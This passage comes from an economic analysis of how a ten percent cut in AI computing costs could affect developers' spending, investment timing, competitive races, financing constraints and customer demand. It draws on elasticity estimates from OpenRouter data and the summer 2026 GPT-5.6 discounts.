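Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as the researchers raised the target performance. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360 times. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.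 This is a very long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM runs used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that the result applies to.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, multiplying chip growth by efficiency growth counts some progress twice, because some of the efficiency gain came from the extra chips. In the extreme case where all of it did, extra computing also raises efficiency, so a saving spent on chips is worth the full 32 days of chip growth, or about 1.2 index points. For these growth rates, the true value is probably between 17 and 32 days.

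Fitted trends can't show where in that range it falls. Computing, research staff and spending on data rose together over the years the trends cover, so several explanations of the progress fit the same history. Experiments can change one factor at a time, but researchers outside the large companies can afford them only at small scale.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to computing. It finds that training computing there grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same level of capability. Closing a 61-fold gap would equal 39 successive ten percent savings, so a developer that is far behind has more to gain from better methods than from cheaper chips.

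### The falling price of a given ability

Customers see this progress as falling prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of running whole benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A further ten percent cut in that cost equals 17 to 24 days of that decline.

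Some of the fall in price came from sellers accepting lower margins. To remove that effect, *The Price of Progress* analyzes open-weight models separately. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition keeps their prices close to cost. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, the paper estimates that efficiency improved by a factor of about 3 a year. Epoch AI gives a far wider range for the overall fall in price, from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. The rate also varies widely by performance level in *The Price of Progress*. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7 for the lowest.

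Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and wrote out longer chains of reasoning before answering. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher running costs. Efficiency gains have therefore lowered the cost of using older abilities, but not the newest ones.

### Training more to run for less

Developers can often get the same performance by spending more on training and less on running the model, or the reverse. For example, they can train a smaller model on more text than would be best if training were the only cost, so that each use takes less computing. Or they can spend less on training and have the model try each problem several times, keeping the best answer.

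In Epoch AI's equation for the trade-off, output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *I* is the computing used to run the model, *T* is the computing used to train it, and *c* sets the rate of exchange between them. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model and the same number to run it. Doubling the computing used to run the model doubles output, because the developer can run twice as many copies. Doubling the training computing also doubles output, because each copy becomes twice as productive. Doubling both therefore gives four times the output for twice the computing, which economists call increasing returns to scale. By the same equation, 11.1 percent more of both gives 23.5 percent more output.

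Cheaper training can also lower running costs. If training gets ten percent cheaper, the developer can do 11.1 percent more of it for the same money. With *c* at 1, the resulting model then needs ten percent less computing to run for the same output. Serving customers took 28 percent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, so this would save 2.8 percent of its total costs. Final training runs were probably about 4 percent of the total, if they took a tenth of research computing, as at OpenAI, so making them ten percent cheaper would directly save only 0.4 percent.

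But that gain looks too large, because if Anthropic could cut its total costs by 2.8 percent by spending another half a percent on training, it would have done so already, without waiting for a lower price. In the equation, the cheapest mix has *c* dollars of training for every dollar of running. If Anthropic already has that mix, spending 4 percent of its costs on training and 28 percent on running would imply a *c* of about 0.15, and 11.1 percent more training would reduce running costs by only 1.6 percent. That is worth about 0.4 percent of total costs, no more than the developer would gain by keeping the saving as cash. The estimate is rough because it compares one year's training with the same year's use, and a model may serve customers for longer. Epoch AI also notes that the trade-off usually works only over a few factors of ten.

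All these calculations assume the developer's budget is fixed, although the growth rates come from years in which budgets rose steeply. If a lower price leads to a larger budget, the extra computing exceeds 11.1 percent. Trend data can't show how often that happens, because nobody has seen the same developer plan the same model at two different prices.

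## How a lower cost changes the decision to build

Economists have standard ways to work out how a buyer would respond to a price it has never faced. The simplest treats a project as a yes-or-no choice.

### Projects near the margin

Suppose a company funds a project only if it expects a return of at least 15 percent. A $50 billion data centre that will bring in $55 billion returns 10 percent, so the company turns it down. If the cost falls to $45 billion, the same $55 billion gives a return of 22 percent, and the company builds.

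For most projects, the saving doesn't change the decision. A project that brings in $70 billion returns 40 percent at the old cost and 56 percent at the new one, so the company builds it either way. A project that brings in $45 billion loses money at the old cost and only breaks even at the new one, so the company doesn't build it in either case. The decision changes only for projects that bring in between $51.75 billion and $57.5 billion, which are the new and old costs plus 15 percent.

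If an industry had 100 possible projects that cost $50 billion each, with revenue spread evenly from about $29 billion to about $86 billion, fifty of them would clear the hurdle. If the cost fell to $45 billion, sixty would. Total spending would rise from $2.5 trillion to $2.7 trillion, even though each project would cost less.

Large projects are also built in stages, so one site can involve several marginal decisions. *AI for AI* (2026), which models investment in power supplies for data centres, finds that the decision to invest depends on the value of the next increment of capacity, not the value of the whole portfolio. Extra supply reduces the revenue from what the owner has already built, so even a very profitable owner can reach a point where it should stop. A cost saving lets the owner build more before reaching that point.

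Cheaper borrowing can have the same effect as a cheaper project. Epoch AI describes a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The company pays 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion of debt that the chip company Broadcom has agreed to support if Anthropic stops paying, and 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion without that support. Over five years, the yearly payment on each dollar borrowed is 7 percent lower at the lower rate. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, since the cheaper debt is also first in line for repayment. But the promise may have lowered the cost of the chips by several percent, even though they were no cheaper to make. By the same calculation, cutting the price of a five-year asset by ten percent is worth as much as reducing the required return from 10 to 6 percent.

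### Choosing the size

Developers usually decide how much computing to buy, so a yes-or-no test doesn't describe their choice. Let *C* be the amount of computing, *p* its price per unit, and *aC*^*t* the value it produces, where *a* is a constant and *t* is between 0 and 1. The exponent *t* is an elasticity, meaning that one percent more computing produces *t* percent more value.

Profit is *aC*^*t* − *pC*. It is highest when one more unit of computing adds exactly as much value as it costs:

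*atC*^(*t*−1) = *p*

Solving for *C* gives the best size:

*C* = (*at* ÷ *p*)^(1/(1−*t*))

The best size is therefore proportional to *p*^(−1/(1−*t*)). Spending is price times size, so it is proportional to *p*^(−*t*/(1−*t*)). A ten percent price cut multiplies *p* by 0.9.

| Value of *t* | Increase in size | Increase in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, for comparison | 11% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 3% |
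| 0.5 | 23% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 52% |

When *t* is low, a developer behaves almost as if its budget were fixed. When *t* is high, a small saving leads to a much larger project, because value rises almost in proportion to size, so the developer can add a lot of computing before another unit stops being worth its cost.

The formula fails if *t* is one or more, because a larger project is then always better. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) models a similar case, in which returns rise so steeply with an AI model's skill that firms invest as much as they can, and for most of them the investment does not pay off. Such a firm is limited by how much money it can raise. If lenders offer the same amount as before, a ten percent price cut lets it buy 11 percent more computing, the same increase as for a firm with a very low *t*.

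Nobody has measured *t* directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Amodei's remarks in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast suggest a low value. He described the returns to computing as "log-linear", so that each extra dollar is worth much less once a developer is spending $50 billion a year on training. If value rises with the logarithm of computing, profit is *a* ln *C* − *pC*, which is highest when the budget *pC* equals *a*, whatever the price. But in an essay a year earlier, Amodei said that companies spend more on training when it becomes more efficient, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed budget. The two statements could both be true if model quality rises with the logarithm of computing but customers will pay a great deal for a slightly better model.

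A developer's budget gives another estimate of *t*. Multiplying both sides of the condition for the best size by *C* gives *pC* = *t* × *aC*^*t*, so a developer at its best size spends a fraction *t* of the value on computing. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure was 57 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If *t* is 0.57, a ten percent price cut would increase its computing by 28 percent and its spending by 15 percent. The true *t* could be lower, because some of that computing went into models that will earn revenue later, or higher, because Anthropic may have wanted more computing than it could get.

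Sales data suggest a still higher value. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds that a frontier model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models, loses 96 percent of its share of revenue in its first year, mostly to newer models from rival companies. A 96 percent fall is 3.2 on a natural-log scale. By the previous section's estimates, effective compute at the frontier grows 10- to 50-fold a year, or 2.3 to 3.9 on the same scale. Dividing the fall in revenue share by the growth in compute implies that a one percent lead in effective compute raises revenue by 0.8 to 1.4 percent.

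That is probably too high for a developer's whole business. OpenRouter's customers care more than most about price and performance, and even among them, a frontier model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks but its share of translation work doesn't fall at all. More importantly, much of the revenue a developer gains by improving its model comes from its competitors, who can improve theirs too.

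The estimate from Anthropic's budget is the most useful of the three for predicting what one developer would do, because it covers a whole business. But a developer can't expand by 28 percent immediately. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI affects the economy, includes adjustment costs for scaling up capacity, which would spread the response over time.

### Buying before the customers arrive

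So far we have assumed that the developer knows what its computing will earn. In practice, AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. If they buy too much, their margins shrink, and if they buy too little, customers leave.

Amodei illustrated this risk in the podcast interview. Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing tenfold each year. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of computing on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

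A ten percent saving would lower that bill to $900 billion, still more than the company would earn. If revenue grew fivefold in the second year instead of tenfold, it would reach $500 billion, and the saving would cover only a fifth of the shortfall.

Forecasts for the whole industry are also off by much more than ten percent. Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose by half, from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). Investors' views of a single company can change even faster. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion of market value in one day in October after its revenue and earnings fell short of expectations (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). By comparison, ten percent of its planned capital spending for the year is about $20 billion.

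So the saving will rarely decide whether a project succeeds, but it can still affect how much capacity a developer plans to buy, and uncertainty can make that effect larger. An extra unit of capacity costs the same whether or not anyone uses it, but it earns money only if someone does. If a unit in use earns twice its cost, the developer should keep buying until the next unit has a 50 percent chance of being used. With a ten percent price cut, it should keep buying until the chance falls to 45 percent.

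If demand were certain, both rules would lead to the same purchase. If the developer's forecasts are typically off by ten percent either way, the second rule means buying about 1 percent more. If they are typically off by a factor of two, it means buying 9 percent more. (These figures assume that demand follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

A company that mainly fears bankruptcy will use a more cautious rule, such as buying only as much computing as it could pay for in a bad year. If it could pay $300 billion, a ten percent price cut lets it buy 11 percent more computing for the same money, as with a fixed budget. Amodei's account of Anthropic's choices is close to this rule. He said the company had bought enough to do well if demand was strong, though not enough for another tenfold increase, and that things would have to go "pretty badly" for it to be in financial trouble.

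### Whether to wait

Although a saving available now encourages building, one expected next year can be a reason to wait. Suppose a project costs $50 billion and will bring in $60 billion, for a profit of $10 billion. If the cost will fall by ten percent in a year, waiting raises the profit to $15 billion. At a 15 percent hurdle rate, that is worth about $13 billion today, which is still more than the $10 billion from building now. Building now is better if waiting a year would reduce revenue by more than $3.5 billion, or about 6 percent.

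Waiting can also be worthwhile when nobody expects a lower price. Suppose the project is equally likely to bring in $80 billion or $40 billion, and the company will know which in a year. If it waits and builds only if the figure is $80 billion, it has an even chance of a $30 billion profit, and that chance is also worth $13 billion today. Economists call this the value of waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when businesses should adopt AI, traces the idea to McDonald and Siegel (1986). A firm should usually require more than a small expected profit before it commits to an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff.

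If the uncertain project becomes ten percent cheaper today, building now is worth $15 billion and waiting is worth $15.2 billion. The saving adds more to the value of building now than to the value of waiting, because a company that waits may never build and so may never use it. But the saving is not quite enough to change the decision. A company can therefore expect a profit equal to a third of its investment, well above its hurdle rate, and still have reason to wait.

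According to the same study, waiting has this value only if the firm can still invest later. A developer that gives up its site and its place in the queue for chips may not get them back.

Delay is also expensive for AI projects. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of powering data centres across the continental United States, including the value of the computing lost while each is under construction. It values an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip at $2.40, the market rental price, because an owner with no better use for the chip could rent it out. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips loses about $175 million for each month of delay.

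The servers in such a site draw up to about 106 megawatts. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the site would cost roughly $4 billion to build. A ten percent saving is therefore worth $400 million, about the value of ten weeks of lost computing.

The researchers found that solar panels with batteries, wired to supply direct current without first converting it to alternating current, were rarely the cheapest source of energy. But these systems took two years to build, while a grid connection took two and a half to five years, depending on the state. Once the researchers counted the value of computing lost while waiting for power, solar was the cheapest option in 85 percent of locations. That figure fell to 55 percent when they assumed that a gas plant could be ready in three years instead of about four. At the median location, solar beat the grid if an hour on a chip was worth at least $1.61.

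In West Texas, the direct-current design saved $570 million over the site's life compared with a similar solar design using alternating current. That is a large saving on energy, but a three-month delay would cost the site about as much.

These figures probably overstate the cost of delay because they count the full rental price of the chips for every idle hour. A company that knows its power will be late can put off buying the chips. It then loses only the profit it would have made from them, and it may get better chips for its money later.

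A developer with a finished model has less reason to wait. At the average rate Zhang and colleagues found, a frontier model loses ten percent of its market share in about a week and a half. The loss in dollars is smaller because the market is growing quickly. A developer might sensibly wait a few weeks for a ten percent saving, but it would need an unusual reason to wait a year.

### Racing a rival

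Competition is one reason companies lose by waiting, and it also affects what they do with a saving. In the interview, Amodei asked whether there is much more for a developer to gain from $1 trillion a year of computing than from $300 billion. Patel replied, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei conceded there would be some gain, but said the company might go bankrupt first.

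A small model shows why a saving can disappear into such a race. Two firms compete for a market worth *V*, and each wins a share equal to its share of their combined computing. The first firm's profit is

*V* × *C*₁ ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂) − *pC*₁

The first firm stops expanding when another unit of computing brings in only what it costs, which happens when *VC*₂ ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂)² = *p*. If the firms are identical, *C*₁ and *C*₂ are equal, so *pC* = *V* ÷ 4. In a market worth $100 billion, each firm spends $25 billion on computing, takes half the market and makes a profit of $25 billion.

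The price doesn't appear on the right-hand side of that last equation. If computing gets ten percent cheaper for both firms, each still spends $25 billion, so the whole saving goes into buying 11 percent more computing. They still split the market equally, and neither makes any more profit.

If only one firm gets the saving, its share rises to 52.6 percent and its profit to $27.7 billion, while its rival's profit falls to $22.4 billion. Both firms' spending barely changes. A developer therefore has good reason to keep a new training method secret and less to gain from a price cut that Nvidia offers to everyone.

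The model also shows why *t* can look higher for one developer than for the industry. Either firm can raise its revenue by buying more computing if the other does not, but when both buy more, their combined revenue stays at $100 billion. An estimate of *t* from one company's sales would therefore overstate how much an industry-wide saving increases total spending.

This model's main weakness is that it fixes the size of the market. If better models attract new customers, the market grows and both firms will spend more. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the business AI companies take from one another is worth only three quarters as much as the benefit customers get without paying for it. They conclude that companies invest too little in the race, though this result relies on a simple model of demand and on holding competitors' strategies fixed.

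The firms also choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes the same feature in the early economic models of research races, published around 1980, and contrasts them with later models in which firms see a rival's progress and respond. Real developers can speed up when a competitor gets close, or give up when it gets too far ahead, and a saving might affect either decision. Developers may also worry about the technology itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and not at all if it is high.

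*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines a contest in which developers spend money on both performance and safety. It finds that a higher computing price for similar firms improves safety only if performance increases faster with spending than safety does. Under that condition, a price cut would reduce safety.

### Funding one step at a time

Developers can decide whether to fund each generation of models as it comes. In the 2023 interview with Shulman, Patel noted that GPT-4 cost perhaps $50–100 million to train, so a run 10,000 times as expensive would cost as much as a large country's economy produces in a year. Shulman answered the objection that further progress would soon cost trillions of dollars by saying that investors need to ask only whether the next step makes sense, given its risks and the revenue it could add.

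He thought a $1 billion run was certain to happen because gaining one percentage point of the search market was worth about that much to Google or Microsoft. A $100 billion run would take several years of large technology companies' research budgets, and investors would agree to it only if each larger model kept opening up new uses. A $1 trillion run would require new chip factories, but a system that could do most human work would justify even that cost, because the world pays $50–70 trillion a year in wages.

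Each of these steps is much larger than the saving. The same budget would cover a project ten times as large only after 22 successive ten percent price cuts. Whether investors fund the next step depends mostly on how much the last model earned.

The saving matters most when a step's expected return is close to the hurdle rate, because investors who refuse to fund it never see the results that might have persuaded them to fund the next one. Suppose a $10 billion model would bring in $11 billion. Its 10 percent return is below a 15 percent hurdle, but at a cost of $9 billion the return would be about 22 percent, and the model would be built. If it then sells better than expected, the saving will also have led to the next generation. This is the reverse of the value of waiting, because investors can learn what they need to know only by building.

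Shulman also described how the sequence could stall. AI has grown partly by drawing money, chips and researchers from other uses, and that can happen only once. If developers reached the $100 billion stage without a big enough payoff, later growth would depend on the slow growth of the whole economy.

Single training runs haven't yet reached the first of these steps, although spending on the data centres and chips they run on has grown much faster.

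### Whether money is the limit

A saving can increase computing only if a shortage of money is limiting it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They have signalled that they will spend more in 2027. Their free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital spending, fell by 70 percent to $62 billion over the latest twelve months. Saving ten percent of this year's capital spending would free more than $72 billion, which would more than double that cash flow.

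Epoch AI, which also included Oracle, found that the companies' capital spending had been growing by about 70 percent a year and their cash from operations by 23 percent. If those trends continued, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. If the companies had kept a ten percent saving instead of building more, that would have happened about four months later.

The largest cloud companies have turned to outside money to fill the gap. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports, and Amazon has sold bonds. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.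 The cloud companies' total debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is now more likely to spread to others. It adds that AI's demand for capital may be helping to push up interest rates around the world. Higher rates could cancel the saving. This would happen if the required return rose from 10 to about 14 percent for servers financed over five years, or from 10 to 11.6 percent for a building financed over twenty years.

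People in the industry disagree about whether money is already the limit. The Information, reporting on a panel with executives from the AI cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, says that capital has become the main bottleneck. But Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for frontier developers. Its main evidence is that lenders provided nearly $50 billion for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

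Both may be right, because the companies differ. Google and Broadcom gain when Anthropic uses more of their chips, so they agreed to cover some of the lenders' losses if payments stopped. A company without such partners has to pay more to borrow or build less. A saving could help most where borrowing is most expensive. If debt covered the full price of Anthropic's leased chips, a ten percent saving would have reduced that debt by about $3.5 billion, which is more than three quarters of the part borrowed at 8.5 percent.

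The clearest evidence on the largest companies comes from Microsoft, which in October cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Chittum reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft had the money and the customers but couldn't get everything it wanted to buy. A lower price would have saved it cash but not brought those deliveries forward.

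Money may become the limit later. A chart from the investment company Vanguard puts spending by the largest cloud companies at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, but only about $1.2 trillion in 2030. If budgets level off like that, a ten percent saving in 2027 would add more computing than the next three years of budget growth. However, forecasters have underestimated this spending before. In January 2026, for example, they underestimated it by about a third.

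## Whether cheaper AI attracts more spending

Investors can fund AI projects ahead of demand for a few years, but eventually customers have to cover the cost. Lower prices will increase customers' total spending only if they buy enough additional AI to more than offset the price cut.

### The dividing line for revenue

If the price elasticity of use is *e* (leaving out the minus sign), a ten percent price cut multiplies use by 0.9^(−*e*). Revenue is price times use, so the cut multiplies revenue by 0.9^(1−*e*).

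| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5.4% | −5.1% |
| 1 | +11.1% | 0 |
| 1.1 | +12.3% | +1.1% |
| 2 | +23.5% | +11.1% |

At an elasticity of one, the extra sales exactly make up for the lower price. Below one, customers use more AI but spend less on it in total.

Higher revenue doesn't always leave more money for the next model, because the developer has to pay to serve the extra use. Suppose a developer has $100 million of sales and spends $40 million on the computing to serve them, and then computing gets ten percent cheaper. If the developer leaves its prices alone, it spends $36 million on computing and has $64 million left. If it cuts its prices by ten percent and the elasticity is 1.1, revenue rises to $101 million, but serving costs go back up to $40 million, which leaves $61 million. With these costs, cutting prices leaves the developer with more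 money than keeping the saving only if the elasticity is above about 1.6.

### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

Suppose a new method lets a model answer questions with ten percent less computing, and the developer lowers its price to match. If customers asked no more questions, total computing would fall by ten percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, they ask 5.4 percent more, so total computing falls by only 5.1 percent and rebound cancels about half the saving. With an elasticity above one, rebound cancels more than the whole saving and total computing rises.

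Economists call that last case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited it in early 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek's cheaply trained models led many people to predict that AI companies would need fewer chips.

The paradox requires total spending on AI to rise when its price falls. People often cite growing use as proof, but use rises after almost any price cut. The introduction to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the paradox only as a rise in the total quantity demanded when prices fall. The paper's later section on demand gives the stricter condition, an elasticity above one.

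The effect on total computing also depends on the kind of saving. If chips get cheaper but models stay the same, each answer takes as much computing as before, so total computing rises with use, even at an elasticity of 0.5. Spending still rises only if the elasticity is above one.

Rebound this strong is uncommon elsewhere. According to a 2025 Epoch AI essay on AI spending, most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use despite some rebound. Better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved drivers money. Water is an exception, since more efficient use has often led people to consume more. Epoch AI concludes that we need data on AI itself rather than an analogy with coal.

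### Comparing sellers of the same model

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. It is hard to tell from sales figures how the price of a token affects use, because better models tend to cost more and attract more customers.

Demirer and colleagues got around this by comparing companies that sell the same model. By late 2025, some open-weight models had more than 20 sellers charging different prices. The researchers collected prices and daily use from the OpenRouter marketplace, and also had data on businesses that use Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They estimated their elasticities from OpenRouter's open-weight models, using 32,539 observations that each cover one seller's sales of one model on one day.

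Comparing all the models on the same day gave an elasticity of only 0.55. Comparing sellers of the same model raised it to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. Its standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95 percent range of about 0.7 to 1.5. A ten percent price cut could therefore have an effect on a seller's revenue anywhere from a 3 percent fall to a 6 percent rise.

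The 1.11 figure may be too high for the models that matter most here. When a customer doesn't pick a seller, OpenRouter's software picks one, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers. Switching between sellers of the same model also takes almost no effort, whereas moving to a different model means testing it first. The method can't cover closed models such as Claude, because all sellers of a given closed model charge nearly the same price.

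The researchers called these estimates preliminary. In 2026 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a new version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, based on OpenRouter data alone. Its abstract covers falling prices, turnover among the leading models and differences between uses, but no longer mentions an elasticity.

Zhang and colleagues do include closed models. They compare models' market shares, controlling for capability, speed and developer, and find an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model. This is probably too low, since expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss. It also conflicts with how companies set prices. A seller facing an elasticity of 0.7 could raise its price and take in more money despite losing some customers, so it should keep raising the price until customers become more sensitive to it.

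By the textbook rule, a seller earns the most when its profit margin equals one divided by the elasticity of demand. Zhang and colleagues use a margin of 60 percent to calculate how quickly a model pays for itself. Under the rule, that margin implies an elasticity of about 1.7. If developers keep prices low to win customers, the true elasticity is lower.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

Popular closed models rarely change price, so the cuts in the summer of 2026 are unusually informative. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9 in three versions: Sol, the most capable, then Terra, then Luna, the cheapest. OpenRouter began selling Terra and Luna at half price on July 27. On July 30, OpenAI cut its own list prices by 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says the company was passing on gains in efficiency. Axios' *OpenAI cuts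 GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

The two discounts applied together. OpenAI originally charged $2.50 per million input tokens for Terra and $1 for Luna, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The list prices fell to $2 for Terra and 20 cents for Luna, and OpenRouter's *GPT-5.6 Terra* page still shows the $2 price. Halving those prices brought Terra to $1 and Luna to 10 cents, so customers were getting 60 percent off Terra and 90 percent off Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* gives the same percentages.

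Compared with the days before the discounts, average daily use rose 5.6 times for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose 1.11 times. To get the implied elasticity, divide the logarithm of the rise in use by the logarithm of the fall in price:

Terra: ln(5.6) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.4) = 1.9

Luna: ln(13.8) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.1) = 1.1

Terra's revenue would have risen to 2.2 times its earlier level, and Luna's to 1.4 times. If we assume that both would have grown as much as Sol anyway, the elasticities drop only slightly, to 1.8 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

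However, the same arithmetic gives an absurd answer for the end of the discount. The price of both models doubled when the half-price offer ended on August 14, but their combined daily use over the next six days was 38 percent higher than during the discount. Customers don't usually buy more because a price has doubled, so something else must have been driving growth. One possible cause is that the models were new. Zhang and colleagues find that a new frontier model's share of an application's traffic takes about four weeks to peak, and Terra and Luna were only 18 days old when the discount began. Some of the 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold increases would therefore have happened at full price.

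Sol, which came out on the same day, is an imperfect comparison because the other discounts may have drawn customers away from it and hidden some of its natural growth. But Sol's use jumped as soon as it got its own half-price offer on August 17, so the discounts clearly had some effect. Part of that effect may have come from customers who had been buying directly from OpenAI and switched to OpenRouter to save money.

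About 32 percent of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the offer were still using them in the six days afterwards, and 18 percent were using them at least as heavily as before. Total use went up even though most customers left, so those who stayed must have been much larger than average.

Taken at face value, the estimates imply quite different results for a seller that cuts its price by ten percent.

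| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Different models compared (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.7 | −3.1% |
| Sellers of the same model compared (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.11 | +1.2% |
| Luna discount | 1.14 | +1.5% |
| Terra discount | 1.88 | +9.7% |

The two discount rows require the most extrapolation to a ten percent saving. A 60 percent discount equals nearly nine successive ten percent cuts, and a 90 percent discount equals about 22. Before switching, a buyer has to test the new model and adapt its own software. A tenfold price difference easily justifies that work, but a ten percent difference might not unless the company's bill is very large.

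### One seller and the whole market

All four rows describe one seller or one model. A seller that cuts its price alone gains business both from people using more AI and from customers leaving its competitors. If every seller cuts its price together, none gains a price advantage, so the new business comes only from people using more AI.

Suppose five sellers each sell 100 units. One cuts its price by ten percent and sells 112, with nine of the extra units coming from its rivals and three from new use. Its elasticity of demand is about 1.1, and its revenue rises slightly. If all five make the same cut, each sells about 103 units at 90 percent of the old price, and total revenue falls by 7 percent. This is why Demirer and colleagues read an elasticity just above one for a single seller as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run.

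It is hard to say how much of the growth was new use and how much was taken from other developers. According to OpenRouter, Terra and Luna's share of all its tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent, and about three quarters of that gain came out of other developers' share. But market shares add up to 100 percent, so competitors would have lost share even if every extra token had been new use. Use of most other developers' models grew during the discount, although use of Anthropic's did not.

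Studies disagree about how much of a new model's use is new and how much comes from existing models. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it came out, with little effect on other companies' models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, seemed to bring in new use. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* concludes more generally that new models rarely take their customers from other developers. That seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a frontier model's first-year losses go mostly to rivals. Timing may explain the difference, because Demirer and colleagues looked at only about 20 days on either side of each release.

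The higher elasticity for a single seller applies only to a saving that rivals don't share, such as one from a secret training method. If cheaper memory chips lower every developer's costs and competition forces them all to pass on the saving, the industry's total revenue could fall.

### When customers have time to respond

Elasticities are usually larger over longer periods, and AI customers are slow to adjust. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only a third of the response to a market change arrives within three weeks, and two thirds within about two months. The half-price offer on Terra and Luna lasted just 19 days. On Azure, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others did over 90 percent of their work on one.

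Building new products takes longer still. Outside a few industries, the applications that turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy", according to the journal version of the Demirer study, as quoted by the newsletter writer asator in *KI ist anders*. Companies can't respond to cheaper tokens through products that don't exist yet. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the long-run response as a threshold effect. Each possible use of AI becomes worthwhile only below a certain price, so a lower price adds new uses as well as expanding old ones.

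Some customers also respond to lower prices by buying better models. During 2025, the median capability score of the tokens sold on OpenRouter rose from 0.30 to 0.44, while the average price per token hardly changed. The journal version, as quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, concludes that firms upgrade as prices fall. An elasticity estimated for one model misses these upgrades, because a customer who switches to a more expensive model counts as a lost sale for the old one.

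Long-run trends capture all these responses, but they also include the effects of everything else that changed. OpenRouter's traffic grew about 35-fold a year, from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71 percent a year. Dividing one trend by the other, again on a logarithmic scale, gives an elasticity of 2.9, which means a ten percent price cut would raise revenue by 22 percent. This estimate is certainly too high, because traffic also grew as OpenRouter won customers from other sales channels and as models became capable of new kinds of work.

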